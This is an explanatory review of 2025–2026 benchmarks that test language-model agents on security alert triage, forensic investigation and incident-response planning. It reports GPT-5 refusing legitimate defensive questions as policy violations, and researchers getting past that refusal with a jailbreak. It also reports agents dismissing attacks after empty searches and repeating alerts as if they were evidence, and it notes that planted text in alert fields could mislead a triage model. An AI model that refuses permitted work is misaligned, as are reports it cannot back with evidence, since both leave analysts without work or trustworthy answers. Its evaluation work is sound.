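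The agent in the example is still useful to an analyst who reads everything it flags, because it cuts the queue from 1,000 alerts to about 273 and misses only 0.3 attacks on average. But an automatic system that isolates a server after each "attack" verdict would cut off 26 or 27 healthy servers for every compromised one.

The share of alerts that are real attacks is uncertain. Begimher and colleagues consider their 40% share of false alarms close to what production systems generate. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports of 40–45% but also field studies with rates approaching 99%. Other triage tests also include a high share of attacks. For example, 55 of the 135 alerts in the set that Jajodia and colleagues include in SIABench are attacks. Because SIR-Bench's version of F-beta uses the rejection rate, its score would stay at 0.94 even if attacks became rare. The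 usual version instead uses precision, the share of "attack" verdicts that are right, and would fall from about 0.96 at SIR-Bench's mix to 0.27 with 10 attacks in 1,000 alerts.

A more practical measure is how many attacks a system finds before it raises more false alarms than analysts can handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses a limit of ten false alarms a day in a simulated company network. A set of simple detection rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Under a looser limit of 100 a day, the rules found 1%.

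Canale then put language models at the end of the process to filter alerts. They removed 90% of the false alarms they saw but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. An attacker could make this worse by planting an innocent explanation in a field that the model would read. The best arrangement used fixed rules to send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model, Google's Gemini 4, close others only when it was highly confident. This system detected 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. Most of the protection came from the fixed rules, which sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The whole system detected only 17% of attacks of the types held back during tuning.

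### Right verdicts without an investigation

An agent can often guess the verdict from the alert alone. Suppose an alert reports that someone used a server's credentials from an outside address. An agent could repeat this, say that it suggests theft, and conclude that the attack is real. The verdict may well be correct, because such alerts often are real, but the agent has added no evidence. Begimher and colleagues call this "alert parroting". Responders would still not know which files the attacker copied or which other accounts to disable.

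SIR-Bench therefore counts new findings, which must meet three conditions. They must be absent from the alert, provide independent evidence about what happened, and require a search with the agent's tools. In the credentials example, the name of the storage area that the attacker copied would count, but the outside address in the alert would not. The main score is coverage:

coverage = expected new findings that the agent reported ÷ all expected new findings

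The agent averaged 5.67 new findings per attack case. It got the verdict right in nearly every attack, but its reported coverage was 41.9%, so it missed more than half of the evidence that experts expected a good investigation to find.

The exact coverage figure is doubtful because it equals the figure for the best category, though the other three are all lower. Weighting the categories by their number of cases gives about 34%. The paper also reports that 68.4% of attack cases had at least five new findings but only 64.6% had at least three, which is impossible.

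A program decides whether a reported finding matches an expected one by measuring how many words they share in the same order. The team tried using a model as the judge but dropped it because human reviewers often disagreed with its matches. They set the program's threshold at 0.42, where its decisions matched those of human markers 91.3% of the time. Shared wording is still a crude guide to meaning. "The attacker assumed the billing role from an outside account" shares nine of its ten words with the same sentence about the backup role, so a finding that names the wrong role could count as a match. The coverage score also has no penalty for false claims, so an agent could raise it by listing every suspicion.

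SIR-Bench uses a model judge to check that the evidence supports the verdict. The judge is instructed to assume that nothing happened unless the report contains concrete evidence beyond the alert. A report that only repeats the alert should fail if the judge applies this rule consistently. The rule mainly guards against unsupported "attack" verdicts, because the judge's starting assumption already matches the verdict of an agent that dismisses an alert without investigating it.

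*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a triage test built from four days of recorded telemetry. The agent starts with one alert and must search a live log system for everything else. The researchers ran five agent designs, all using OpenAI's April 2025 model GPT-4.1, on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The main problem was careless dismissals. The best design, which made at most three searches before answering, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the more elaborate designs did worse.

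Part of the explanation is that the agents treated an empty search result as grounds for closing an alert, though it may only mean that they searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. In the investigation logs, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which the agent's searches found no records. Asking an agent to review its own decision also backfired. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

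Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict, and a dismissal needs stronger evidence than an escalation. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a big improvement, though failures on these same alerts had guided the system's design. The test also has a shortcut, because two web-server detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that checked only the rule number would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating every agent in the study without investigating anything. The agents did not have the answers, but developers who adjust a system on these alerts could easily exploit the pattern by accident.

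The harness can also make it hard to tell what the model contributes. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) tested small models on simulated alerts about a web service. Llama 3.1 8B, from the model family behind Foundation-Sec-8B and Primus, requested another search at all 3,389 decisions and never gave a verdict. When a control program chose the searches and ended the investigation once the evidence was strong enough, Llama completed 91.7% of cases, the same share the program completed without a language model. A triage result for Foundation-Sec-8B in a harness like this would reveal very little about Cisco's security training.

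### Verdicts from real SOCs

Staged incidents have reliable labels because the researchers know what they did. Real SOC records contain more natural noise, but their labels may be less reliable because they come from decisions made by busy analysts.

The largest public collection of labelled incidents is Microsoft's GUIDE, which has a million incidents that customers' own analysts labelled as real attacks, false alarms, or suspicious but expected activity. Freitas and Gharib (2024) released it with *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, which also describes Microsoft's triage system. That system had 87% precision and 41% recall in the company's internal tests. Despite the "Copilot" name, it is a random forest, an older machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, so those figures are not evidence about language models.

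Liu and Wang decided against using GUIDE to test triage agents, although it looks ideal for the purpose. They found that knowing which organisation an incident came from was enough to remove about two-thirds of the uncertainty about its label. Some large organisations gave every incident the same label. Within an organisation, looking up its past verdicts on alerts from the same detector gave the right answer 91.1% of the time. A model could therefore score well by learning each organisation's labelling habits. Knowing those habits is useful in a real SOC, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can work out what happened.

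*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) extends GUIDE with expert rankings of which incidents to handle first in the queues of 499 organisations. The experts had the full security context when they ranked the incidents, but the public file contains only scrubbed identifiers and the rankings.

Wei and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor Fluency Security, used several thousand investigations from production SOCs. The records include the analysts' searches and results as well as their final verdicts. The reported false-positive rate was 24.9% for a single agent with tools and 14.2% for a team of specialised agents, but the team took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. These rates are hard to interpret because they are defined in terms of wrong "no action needed" verdicts, which would normally count as missed attacks, and the main results do not include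 a detection rate.

The most direct comparison between a model trained for triage and general models comes from the security company CrowdStrike. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) used analyst-labelled alerts from Windows computers in a large SOC. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on eight weeks of these alerts, and it was right 82.6% of the time on alerts from a later week. On a sample of 1,000 test alerts, Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger general model from Anthropic, was right 66.6% of the time. Claude dismissed 97% of the harmless alerts but caught only 47% of the malicious ones.

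Part of that gap is probably due to missing local knowledge. Early on, Khanna and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the instructions for their untrained model. Accuracy on a separate validation set rose from 62.0% to 87.5%, almost the same as the 87.7% that the fully trained model later reached on validation data. The improved instructions consisted largely of numerical cut-offs, such as calling an alert harmless if a file was common enough. The team rejected them as brittle and unhelpful to analysts. But since such instructions added about 25 points, Claude may have been held back more by not knowing this SOC's rules of thumb than by an inability to reason about attacks.

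CrowdStrike's model also became less reliable over time. The team added a second model to estimate confidence and set a threshold at which 98% of automatic dismissals would be correct. Analysts were comfortable closing alerts without review at that level. In the later test week, 90.8% of these dismissals were correct, so about one in eleven automatically closed alerts was malicious. The published rates imply that roughly 60% of the sampled alerts were malicious. In a SOC with fewer attacks, a smaller share of the dismissals would be wrong.

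Training for triage may also make a model worse at recognising new attacks. Canale first fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on labelled alerts. The model then wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types missing from its training. Canale next applied reinforcement learning, which had improved CrowdStrike's model, and the error rate rose to between 43% and 86% in six separate runs. CrowdStrike tested its model on alerts from the same SOC and did not hold back any attack types, so its 82.6% is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

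## Investigations of recorded logs and forensic files

Researchers usually test how well a model investigates a confirmed attack by giving it recorded evidence. They save the logs, network traffic or memory of attacked machines once, and any number of models can then examine the same copy. This costs much less than staging the attack again for every model. It also removes the time pressure, because the attacker in a recording does nothing new while the model works.

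Four such tests differ most in how much help the model gets at the start. ExCyTIn-Bench and SIABench give it a specific question, such as which account an attacker used. AuditBench gives it a short log excerpt and the kind of activity to look for. The Cyber Defense Benchmark gives it a database of logs and no question.

### One investigation, from alert to answer

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses logs from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that exists to demonstrate security products. The researchers replayed eight real attacks there, including a ransomware campaign and an email fraud. This gave them 57 tables of sign-ins, emails, device activity and other telemetry, along with the alerts that the security tools raised. Each alert lists the accounts, machines, files and addresses involved, so the researchers could link alerts that share an item. For each question,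 a program picks two alerts from the same attack, and a language model writes a question that describes one alert and asks for an item from the other. The researchers made 7,542 questions this way and use 589 as the test.

One question describes a sign-in from an anonymous internet address at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024, and the answer is the security identifier (SID) of the account involved in a suspicious inbox rule. A SID is the code Windows uses to identify an account. Attackers who take over a mailbox often add a rule that hides or forwards messages. Wu and colleagues published a full run by an agent that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The agent could search the tables with SQL, a standard database language, and had to write its reasoning before each query.

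The agent first listed the tables and searched the sign-in records for the address and time. The search failed because it used a column name that didn't exist. The agent looked up the right name and tried again, but found nothing, so it widened the search to the whole day and found the sign-in and the user's ID. It then searched two tables of email records for the user and found the ID of a message. It searched the alert evidence for that message and found an alert about a click on a possibly malicious link. The agent looked up the SID attached to this alert and submitted it at step 16.

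The answer was correct. The reference solution takes only two steps, finding the user's ID and using it to look up the SID. Seven of the agent's 16 steps were failed queries or attempts to learn how the database was organised. Widening the search after an empty result was good practice, and the triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often failed to do it. But the agent never queried for an inbox rule. It found the SID through an alert about a link and assumed that the same account had the rule. It still got full marks, although it could not have shown the rule to a responder who asked to see it.

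A correct answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer can earn 0.4 if it contains what the agent should have found in the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. GPT-4o judges the answers, and Wu and colleagues found no mistakes when they checked 163 of its results by hand. The marking is lenient in that an answer naming two accounts counts as correct if one of them is right. Security experts told the researchers that narrowing the search to two is still useful. It would be less useful for containment, because disabling both accounts would lock out an innocent user.

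Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o averaged 0.293 and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, averaged 0.456. Microsoft (2025) reported 56.2% for GPT-5 that October. The 2026 conference version of the paper adds GPT-5.1, which scored 0.582, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.606, both from November 2025. Because scores include partial credit, Claude answered at most 60.6% of the questions correctly.

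Much of the difficulty of ExCyTIn-Bench lies in using the database. Across models, the correlation between the share of queries that worked and the average reward was 0.86. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o and a limit of 15 steps, the average reward was 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.213 with raw logs alone, and 0.459 with alerts alone. The agent did best with alerts alone because the researchers had built the questions from the alerts. A high score therefore partly reflects skill at following connections between alerts, and is weaker evidence of the ability to find an attack that the detection tools missed.

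### Forensic files and leading questions

Investigators also work with evidence that isn't in tables, such as recorded network traffic, copies of a computer's memory and suspicious documents. SIABench, which Jajodia and colleagues published in March 2026, covers such evidence with 25 scenarios and 229 questions from three websites that train security analysts. Eight scenarios involve network traffic, seven involve memory or disk images, six involve malicious files, and four involve phishing emails, phishing kits or logs.

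The agent works on a Linux machine with command-line forensic tools and can install more. It gets one question at a time. After each command, the model summarises the output so that long logs don't fill up its input. A language model grades each answer against the ground truth, which the researchers took from published walkthroughs and checked against the files.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 11 models. It answered an average of 81.7% of the questions in each scenario, and all of them in eight scenarios. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% but fully solved only five scenarios. GPT-4o averaged 57.9% and solved three. None of the three Llama 3.1 models fully solved a scenario, and the smallest, with eight billion parameters, averaged 7.0%.

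Claude answered 81.7% of the questions correctly but finished only a third of the 25 scenarios, because finishing a scenario requires getting all of its roughly nine questions right. If each answer had an independent 81.7% chance of being right, Claude would have finished about 16% of the scenarios (0.817⁹), or four of them. It finished more because its mistakes were clustered, with one early failure often causing several later ones. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer any of the questions about the PDF.

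The way models fail has also changed. The smallest Llama model ran out of turns on 62.9% of questions, usually because it repeated the same commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of turns on 5.2% and gave up on 1.6%, but answered 11.5% incorrectly. Wrong answers are the bigger problem for a SOC because an analyst can see that an agent has given up but may not notice that it has named the wrong machine.

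GPT-5 flagged some of the defensive questions as policy violations, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's restrictions. GPT-5's score is therefore a fair measure of its skill, but it probably overstates how well the model would perform for a SOC in normal use.

#### Rewording the questions

Jajodia and colleagues changed the port-scan question to start with whether a scan had happened. They also removed clues about the type of file to look for and the number of addresses to find, and dropped questions that depended on outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family.

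Rewording the question helped in one example and hurt in another. When GPT-4o-mini got the original port-scan question, it looked at which machines exchanged the most traffic and named the victim as the attacker. With the new wording, it first considered what a scan looks like, then examined connections to individual ports and named the right machine. The other question originally asked for the address of a PHP file that the attacker had visited, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it by searching a copy of the computer's memory for ".php". The new wording didn't mention PHP, so Claude searched for other file types, found nothing useful and gave up.

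The port-scan example suggests that a leading question can encourage a model to skip analysis, and the PHP example shows how much searching such a question can save. Jajodia and colleagues did not run the whole test with both sets of questions, so the average effect is unknown. They also acknowledge that the new questions still guide the model, which learns something about the likely course of the attack when a question about credential theft follows one about a port scan. They consider this acceptable because they want to compare models with junior analysts, who often work through specific questions from a senior colleague.

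#### Guarding against memorised answers

Walkthroughs of all 25 scenarios are public, so a model may have read the answers during training. To make the scenarios harder to recognise, Jajodia and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, removed the names of companies and people, and gave the evidence files neutral names, so that `lala.pcap` became `capture.pcap`. These steps should make simple recall less likely. But renaming a file leaves its contents unchanged, so an unusual address in the network traffic could still match one in a walkthrough.

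The SIABench evaluation also covered network-traffic cases published after the models' training data ended. On seven cases from after April 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41 of 68 questions correctly (60%) and GPT-4o answered 25 (37%). Their averages on SIABench's own network cases were higher, at 69% and 51%. On four cases from after September 2024, GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 (85%), close to its SIABench average of 88% for network cases, and GPT-4o answered 15 (75%).

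Jajodia and colleagues conclude that memorised answers had little influence on the main scores, but the trial supports this only weakly. GPT-4o's score doubled between the two sets of new cases, so the sets clearly differed a lot in difficulty, which could hide or exaggerate an effect of memorising. The researchers also kept the original wording of the new questions, and any clues in it may have made up for the lack of familiar material. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on the main test, because its training data ran to July 2025 and too few newer cases had confirmed answers.

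#### The alert set

SIABench has a separate set of 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic. Each alert comes with a recording of about 10,000 packets (the small units in which networks carry data), and the model must decide whether the alert is real. The table combines the results for both collections.

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 (95%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
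| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 (98%) | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 (93%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 (85%) | 46 of 80 (58%) |

GPT-5's rejection rate is far above the 73.4% that Begimher and colleagues reported for their agent on SIR-Bench, but the SIABench alerts are probably easier. In the larger collection, harmless and malicious traffic come in separate recordings, so a model could judge the recording as a whole without working out what caused the alert. In a real network, the attacker's packets would be mixed with harmless traffic.

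### Logs that someone has already selected

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, June 2026) introduced AuditBench, which tests how well models read system audit logs. These logs record low-level activity, such as the files a program opens and the network connections it makes. One three-minute scenario on Windows produced 1.78 million lines. The researchers used a standard tool to condense them to 3,189 lines, each recording an action by one thing on another, such as a program writing to a file.

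AuditBench has 51 scenarios. The researchers staged 25 of them and took the other 26 from a public collection by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Models do four tasks:

- decide whether the log shows an attack
- find persistence, meaning anything that lets the attacker keep access, such as the scheduled task on the manufacturer's file server
- find lateral movement, in which the attacker connects from one machine to another in order to control it
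- find exfiltration, in which the attacker copies data out

Researchers had already chosen a stretch of log, often only 20 seconds long, around each attack. The harness passes it to the models in chunks of 400 condensed lines, so they don't search for anything. This separates the ability to recognise an attack from the ability to write database queries, which strongly influenced ExCyTIn-Bench scores.

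The next table adds up the results for the condensed logs from both sources. Each cell gives the number of attack steps found and, after the semicolon, the number of false findings.

| Model | Persistence (9) | Lateral movement (24) | Exfiltration (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5; 3 | 2; 3 | 7; 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7; 8 | 5; 12 | 5; 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8; 42 | 11; 45 | 7; 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7; 25 | 12; 41 | 7; 18 |
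| Llama 4 Maverick | 4; 18 | 5; 19 | 3; 5 |

GPT-5 raised few false findings but missed nearly all the lateral movement. Google's two Gemini models found more of the attack steps but also raised many false findings. Anand and colleagues give false-positive rates for these three tasks as a share of all log lines, which makes the mistakes look negligible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for lateral movement is about 0.06%, yet 45 of its 56 findings were wrong.

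The results were similar when the models only had to detect whether there was an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected all ten attacks but also flagged 134 of 166 harmless chunks as malicious. GPT-5 also detected all ten, with 15 false alarms. This task's scoring favours models that flag chunks readily, because flagging any chunk of an attack scenario counts as success even if the chunk contains nothing malicious.

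Names caused many of the errors. Anand and colleagues examined 19 harmless items that at least four of the five models had flagged. For 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on file or task names. One was a scheduled task called `clear_logs`, which several models took for an attempt to destroy evidence. Another involved a script with "login_keys" in its name. An analyst who knew the company might recognise both as routine maintenance. Attackers could also exploit this reliance by giving their own tasks innocuous names.

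Even people could disagree about four of the 19, which involve activity such as switching off system integrity checks. DARPA labels this activity harmless, but some security teams would want to know about it. However, most of the false findings (350) were each made by only one or two models. Comparing answers from several models could therefore remove many of them, although it would cost more and might also remove correct findings that only one model made.

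### Searching without a question

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) gives the model much less information to start with. It tests threat hunting, which means looking for signs of an attack without an alert to prompt the search. The agent must use SQL to search a database of 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records and submit the exact time of every malicious event. A simulator creates the attacks by combining recordings of 106 real attack procedures into longer campaigns with new times and names.

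Five models worked on 26 of these campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, flagging only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No model found all the events in any run. Chona and colleagues' pass mark for unsupervised use in a SOC is finding at least half of the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic (the catalogue's term for an attacker's aim, such as stealing passwords). Claude reached this level on five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

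Claude can find over half the events for five tactics but under 4% overall only if those tactics account for a small share of the events, or if the researchers calculated the two figures differently. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives 4.49% for the same model, possibly from another version of the results, and a coverage score of 0.46. Because one action by an attacker can leave many log records, an agent could find a record of every action and still have a very low score.

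The ground truth also comes from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in a public format. A program that ran the same rules would probably find most of the events counted as missed immediately, perhaps with some false alarms. The test therefore partly measures how closely the events a model flags as malicious match rules it hasn't seen, although this doesn't make the models' result good.

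Simbian, the company behind the test, sells AI systems for security teams and has an interest in showing that a model alone is not enough. Its founder, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the three researchers. TechIntelPro's *Simbian publishes world's first cyber defense benchmark* describes the agent as a simple loop of reasoning and action, and reports that Opus 4.6 found three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash at roughly 100 times the cost. In SecurityBrief, Kumar says that Simbian's own system reaches 95% accuracy in customers' networks with a sophisticated harness. That figure can't be compared with the 3.8%, because accuracy in a live SOC could mean getting triage verdicts right, which is much easier than finding every malicious record.

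*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) provides a more informative test of open investigation. Its logs, generated for 56 attacks based on published reports, contain 16.4 million records, fewer than 0.07% of which belong to an attack. The agent starts with three unconfirmed leads, only one of which is real, and has to write a report that cites specific records for each claim.

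In a reconstruction of a 2019 attack, for example, the agent started from a suspicious web request. It followed the sender's address to a later request for a file called `error2.aspx`, and used the server's logs to identify the program that had created the file. It then traced the programs that ran next and found that one had connected to an outside address. It also noticed a harmless certificate check from about the same time and left it out of the report.

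The score counts actions rather than records, which avoids the main weakness of the Cyber Defense Benchmark. An action counts only if the agent has enough records to establish it, and any sufficient combination will do. Often this takes more than one record. For instance, one might show that process 4120 created a file, and another would be needed to identify the program.

On average, eleven models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions but cited enough for only 25.0%. A remediation plan depends on the report, so a record that an agent retrieved but left out of it won't help remove the attacker. SIR-Bench's agent also reported less than half of the expected findings.

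Wang and colleagues also repeated investigations with some of the logs removed. When agents had only the logs from computers and servers, without separate network logs, their average score fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But they failed to prove 35.5% of the actions they had proved with full logs, even though the remaining logs contained enough evidence. The average fell so little because they proved other actions instead. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each report came from a separate run. Either way, a SOC that relied on a single run could get quite a different account of the same attack.

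### How much the question helps

Models score much higher on the tests with specific questions than on those without. GPT-5 was tested on all four of the main tests, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap. The next table gives the best result for each test. The AuditBench result combines the 40 attack steps in the three search tasks.

| Test and date of results | Starting point | GPT-5 | Best result |
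|---|---|---|---|
| SIABench, March 2026 | A series of specific questions | 80.7% of answers | 81.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| ExCyTIn-Bench, October 2025 (GPT-5) and 2026 (best) | One question, with details of an alert | 0.562 reward | 0.606, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| AuditBench, June 2026 | A type of activity and a selected stretch of log | 35% of attack steps | 65%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark, April 2026 | A database of logs | No more than 3.8% of malicious events | 3.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 |

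Too much else changes from row to row to attribute this to removing the question. A SIABench agent can get a mark for finding one address, while a Cyber Defense Benchmark agent has to list every malicious event. The evidence, the tools and the limits on the agent's work also differ. AuditBench doesn't fit a simple pattern, because GPT-5 was told what to look for and didn't have to search, but still missed most of the attack steps.

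Experiments within a single test are better evidence. Jajodia and colleagues gave agents the same SIABench questions either one at a time or all at once. GPT-5 scored 11 to 15 percentage points lower in each category when given them all at once, and the older models mostly lost more. Every agent had all the questions, so this drop came only from having to decide what to work on and keep track of it. An agent given no questions would also have to work out what to ask.

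Wu and colleagues normally gave the agent a separate database for each attack, with 365,000 rows on average. When they gave GPT-4o the full 44 days of logs instead, about 39 times as many rows, its average reward fell only from 0.260 to 0.248. They think this is because most questions mention a time, which narrows the agent's search. If so, a large log is much less of an obstacle when the question includes a time, and the low scores on the Cyber Defense Benchmark are probably due more to the lack of a starting point than to the number of records.

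More precise instructions can also help. Anand and colleagues rewrote their AuditBench prompts to describe each kind of attack activity in more detail and rule out common false alarms. They measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses attack steps or raises false findings. GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.58 for persistence and from 0.12 to 0.62 for exfiltration. While rewriting the prompts, they looked at mistakes on some of the test scenarios, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new logs. They also changed the format and asked for more reasoning, which may explain some of the gain.

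*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) likewise reports better results when a model follows a fixed sequence of analysis steps than when it plans the work itself. A SOC can supply this kind of guidance about method for any incident, unlike questions that depend on already knowing what the attacker did.

These results make it likely that removing the question lowers scores, perhaps by a lot, but none of the studies isolates the effect. To isolate it, researchers would need to keep the attacks, logs, tools and scoring the same and change only the starting information. APTInvestBench would suit such a test well. Researchers could give some agents the three leads and others a list of questions about the same actions, then compare how many actions each group proved.

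### Which models the scores describe

The newest models in the four main tests, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were available by April 2026. There are no scores for GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Results on ExCyTIn-Bench rose quickly between 2024 and late 2025, so current models would probably do better on the guided tests. It is harder to guess how they would do on the Cyber Defense Benchmark, where even the best model scored very low.

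The lack of defence-specialised models is a bigger gap. The published results of the four tests do not include Foundation-Sec-8B, Primus, RedSage, CyberPal 2.0 or MiST. The closest evidence is discouraging for the smallest of these models. Foundation-Sec-8B and Primus both build on Llama 3.1 8B, whose instruction-tuned version failed 94% of SIABench's questions, mostly by repeating commands until it ran out of turns. Wu and colleagues left Llama 3 8B out of their main results because it solved so little. Security knowledge would not obviously fix this, since the main problem was operating the tools.

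Training on actual investigations might help more, and Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 253 successful runs from ExCyTIn-Bench, leaving out two of the eight attacks to test whether the training would carry over. The overall average reward hardly changed, rising from 0.293 to 0.298. On the two omitted attacks, the reward fell from 0.293 to 0.241 and from 0.364 to 0.091. The second of these attacks has only 11 questions, so the drop there amounts to about three answers.

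## Response plans scored by simulated recovery

After an investigation, responders must decide what to do and in what order. There is no single right answer, so in August 2025 Hammar and colleagues treated response as a planning problem with a fixed goal. A plan scores well if it returns a compromised system to a secure, working state in few steps. They presented a revised version of their planner at a conference in February 2026, and Hammar has co-written papers on three successors.

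### Six goals and a step count

The planner tracks progress with a *recovery state*, a list of six goals that each have the value 1 if met and 0 if not. The goals come from MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of defensive techniques:

- containment: the attack can no longer spread
- assessment: responders know how far the attack went and how serious it is
- preservation: the forensic evidence is safe
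- eviction: the attacker has lost access and no malicious code remains
- hardening: the same attack would not work again
- restoration: services are running and users can get back in

The response starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and ends at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). At each step the planner proposes an action, which can be anything from a single command to a long procedure, and the state changes according to the action's effect. Some actions meet two goals at once. In a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic, the right filter both contains the attack and cuts off the attacker. Other actions change nothing, such as a malware scan that misses the malicious program. The recovery time T is the number of steps until all six goals are met:

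T = min{t > 0 : state after step t = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)}

In the evaluation, an action that includes unnecessary work adds two to T instead of one.

In one test incident, the ransomware CryptoDefense has infected a Windows XP server, which is contacting an address the attacker controls. The ground-truth plan has six actions, one for each goal. The table compares its score with those of two invented variations.

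| Action | Goal | Ground-truth plan | With unnecessary work | Without containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the server and block the attacker's address | Containment | 1 | 1 | left out |
| Search network traffic for other infected machines | Assessment | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy the server's disk | Preservation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wipe the disk | Eviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upgrade all servers from Windows XP | Hardening | 1 | 1 | 1 |
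| Restore data from a backup and reconnect the server | Restoration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery time | | 6 | 7 | never recovers |

In the plan with unnecessary work, staff restart every machine on the network while they search the traffic. The search still meets its goal but now adds two to T. If the restart were a separate action, it would add two by itself, and T would be eight. The same unnecessary work can therefore get different scores depending on how the model divides its plan into actions.

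Without containment, the state stops at (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Hammar and colleagues count this as a failed recovery and report such failures separately from T. But if the model adds the containment step at the end, T as defined is six, the same as for the ground-truth plan, even though the ransomware could spread during the other five actions.

### How the planner chooses an action

The planner's fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model both proposes the next action and predicts the recovery state. Its 68,000 training examples are instruction-answer pairs, though Hammar and colleagues' conference slides describe them as incidents. Each instruction contains logs, the actions taken so far and one task. An incident with a six-step plan could supply a dozen pairs, so the number of different incidents is probably much lower than 68,000.

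Only 500 of the pairs came from attacks that the researchers ran on a virtual network of 64 machines. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 generated the rest from those examples. Most of the planner's training data therefore came from two of the general models it was later compared with.

In the conference version, Hammar and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the share of proposed actions matching the correct one from 16% to 89% on held-out examples. The F1 score for choosing the right type of action, such as containment or hardening, rose only from 0.93 to 0.97, because the model was already good at this before fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught it to write actions in the style of the dataset. Matching that style may also have helped in the main evaluation, because the same team wrote the ground-truth plans.

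Before the model proposes anything, a program extracts identifiers such as addresses and CVE numbers from the logs. It looks them up in Open Threat Exchange, a shared collection of threat information, and adds the results to the prompt. The researchers give the example of a model with training data ending in 2020 that must respond to an incident involving CVE-2021-44228, a flaw discovered later. The lookup lets the model suggest measures specific to that flaw, when it could otherwise only suggest isolating the machine.

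The planner then gets three candidate actions from the model and simulates a recovery from each. The model predicts the state after the candidate action, generates another action, predicts the next state, and continues until it predicts that all six goals are met. The planner runs three simulations per candidate and averages the number of steps. If the candidates average four, three and three steps, it chooses one of the two that average three. A useless action should score worse because it adds a step without bringing recovery closer.

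The language model produces every part of these simulations. The planner does not check whether a command would run or whether the attacker would really lose access.

### The bound on useless actions

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. Their planner can recommend such an action either because all the candidates are useless or because the simulations fail to identify a useful one. They analyse the two cases separately.

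If each candidate has probability h of being useless, all N candidates are useless with probability h^N. The true value of h is unknown, so the researchers estimate it by checking L sampled actions. With ĥ as the estimate and ε as a margin of error,

P(h ≥ ĥ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

The researchers used 30 samples, so ε has to be about 0.28 for 99% confidence. If three of the 30 actions were useless, the true rate could be as high as 38%, and the chance that all three candidates would be useless is at most 0.38³, about 5%. With ten candidates it would be below 0.01%, which is why they can say that more planning time makes the risk as small as one likes.

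That only helps if the planner can recognise a useful candidate when it has one. The proof guarantees this when

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest amount by which any useful action shortens the expected recovery. J is the longest expected recovery time from any state, and J′ is the model's estimate of it. The error η measures how far the model's predictions of the next state can differ from what happens, on a scale from 0 to 2. The proof also assumes that both recovery times are finite and that the planner runs enough simulations for the averages to be accurate.

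This condition is very demanding. Suppose a useful action saves one step and the longest recovery takes six steps, both in reality and in the model's estimate. Then η must be below 1 ÷ (2 × 6 × 7), or about 0.012. If each action has one definite result, the model can assign at most 0.6% probability to wrong results for every possible state and action. A small model working from incomplete logs is unlikely to be that accurate.

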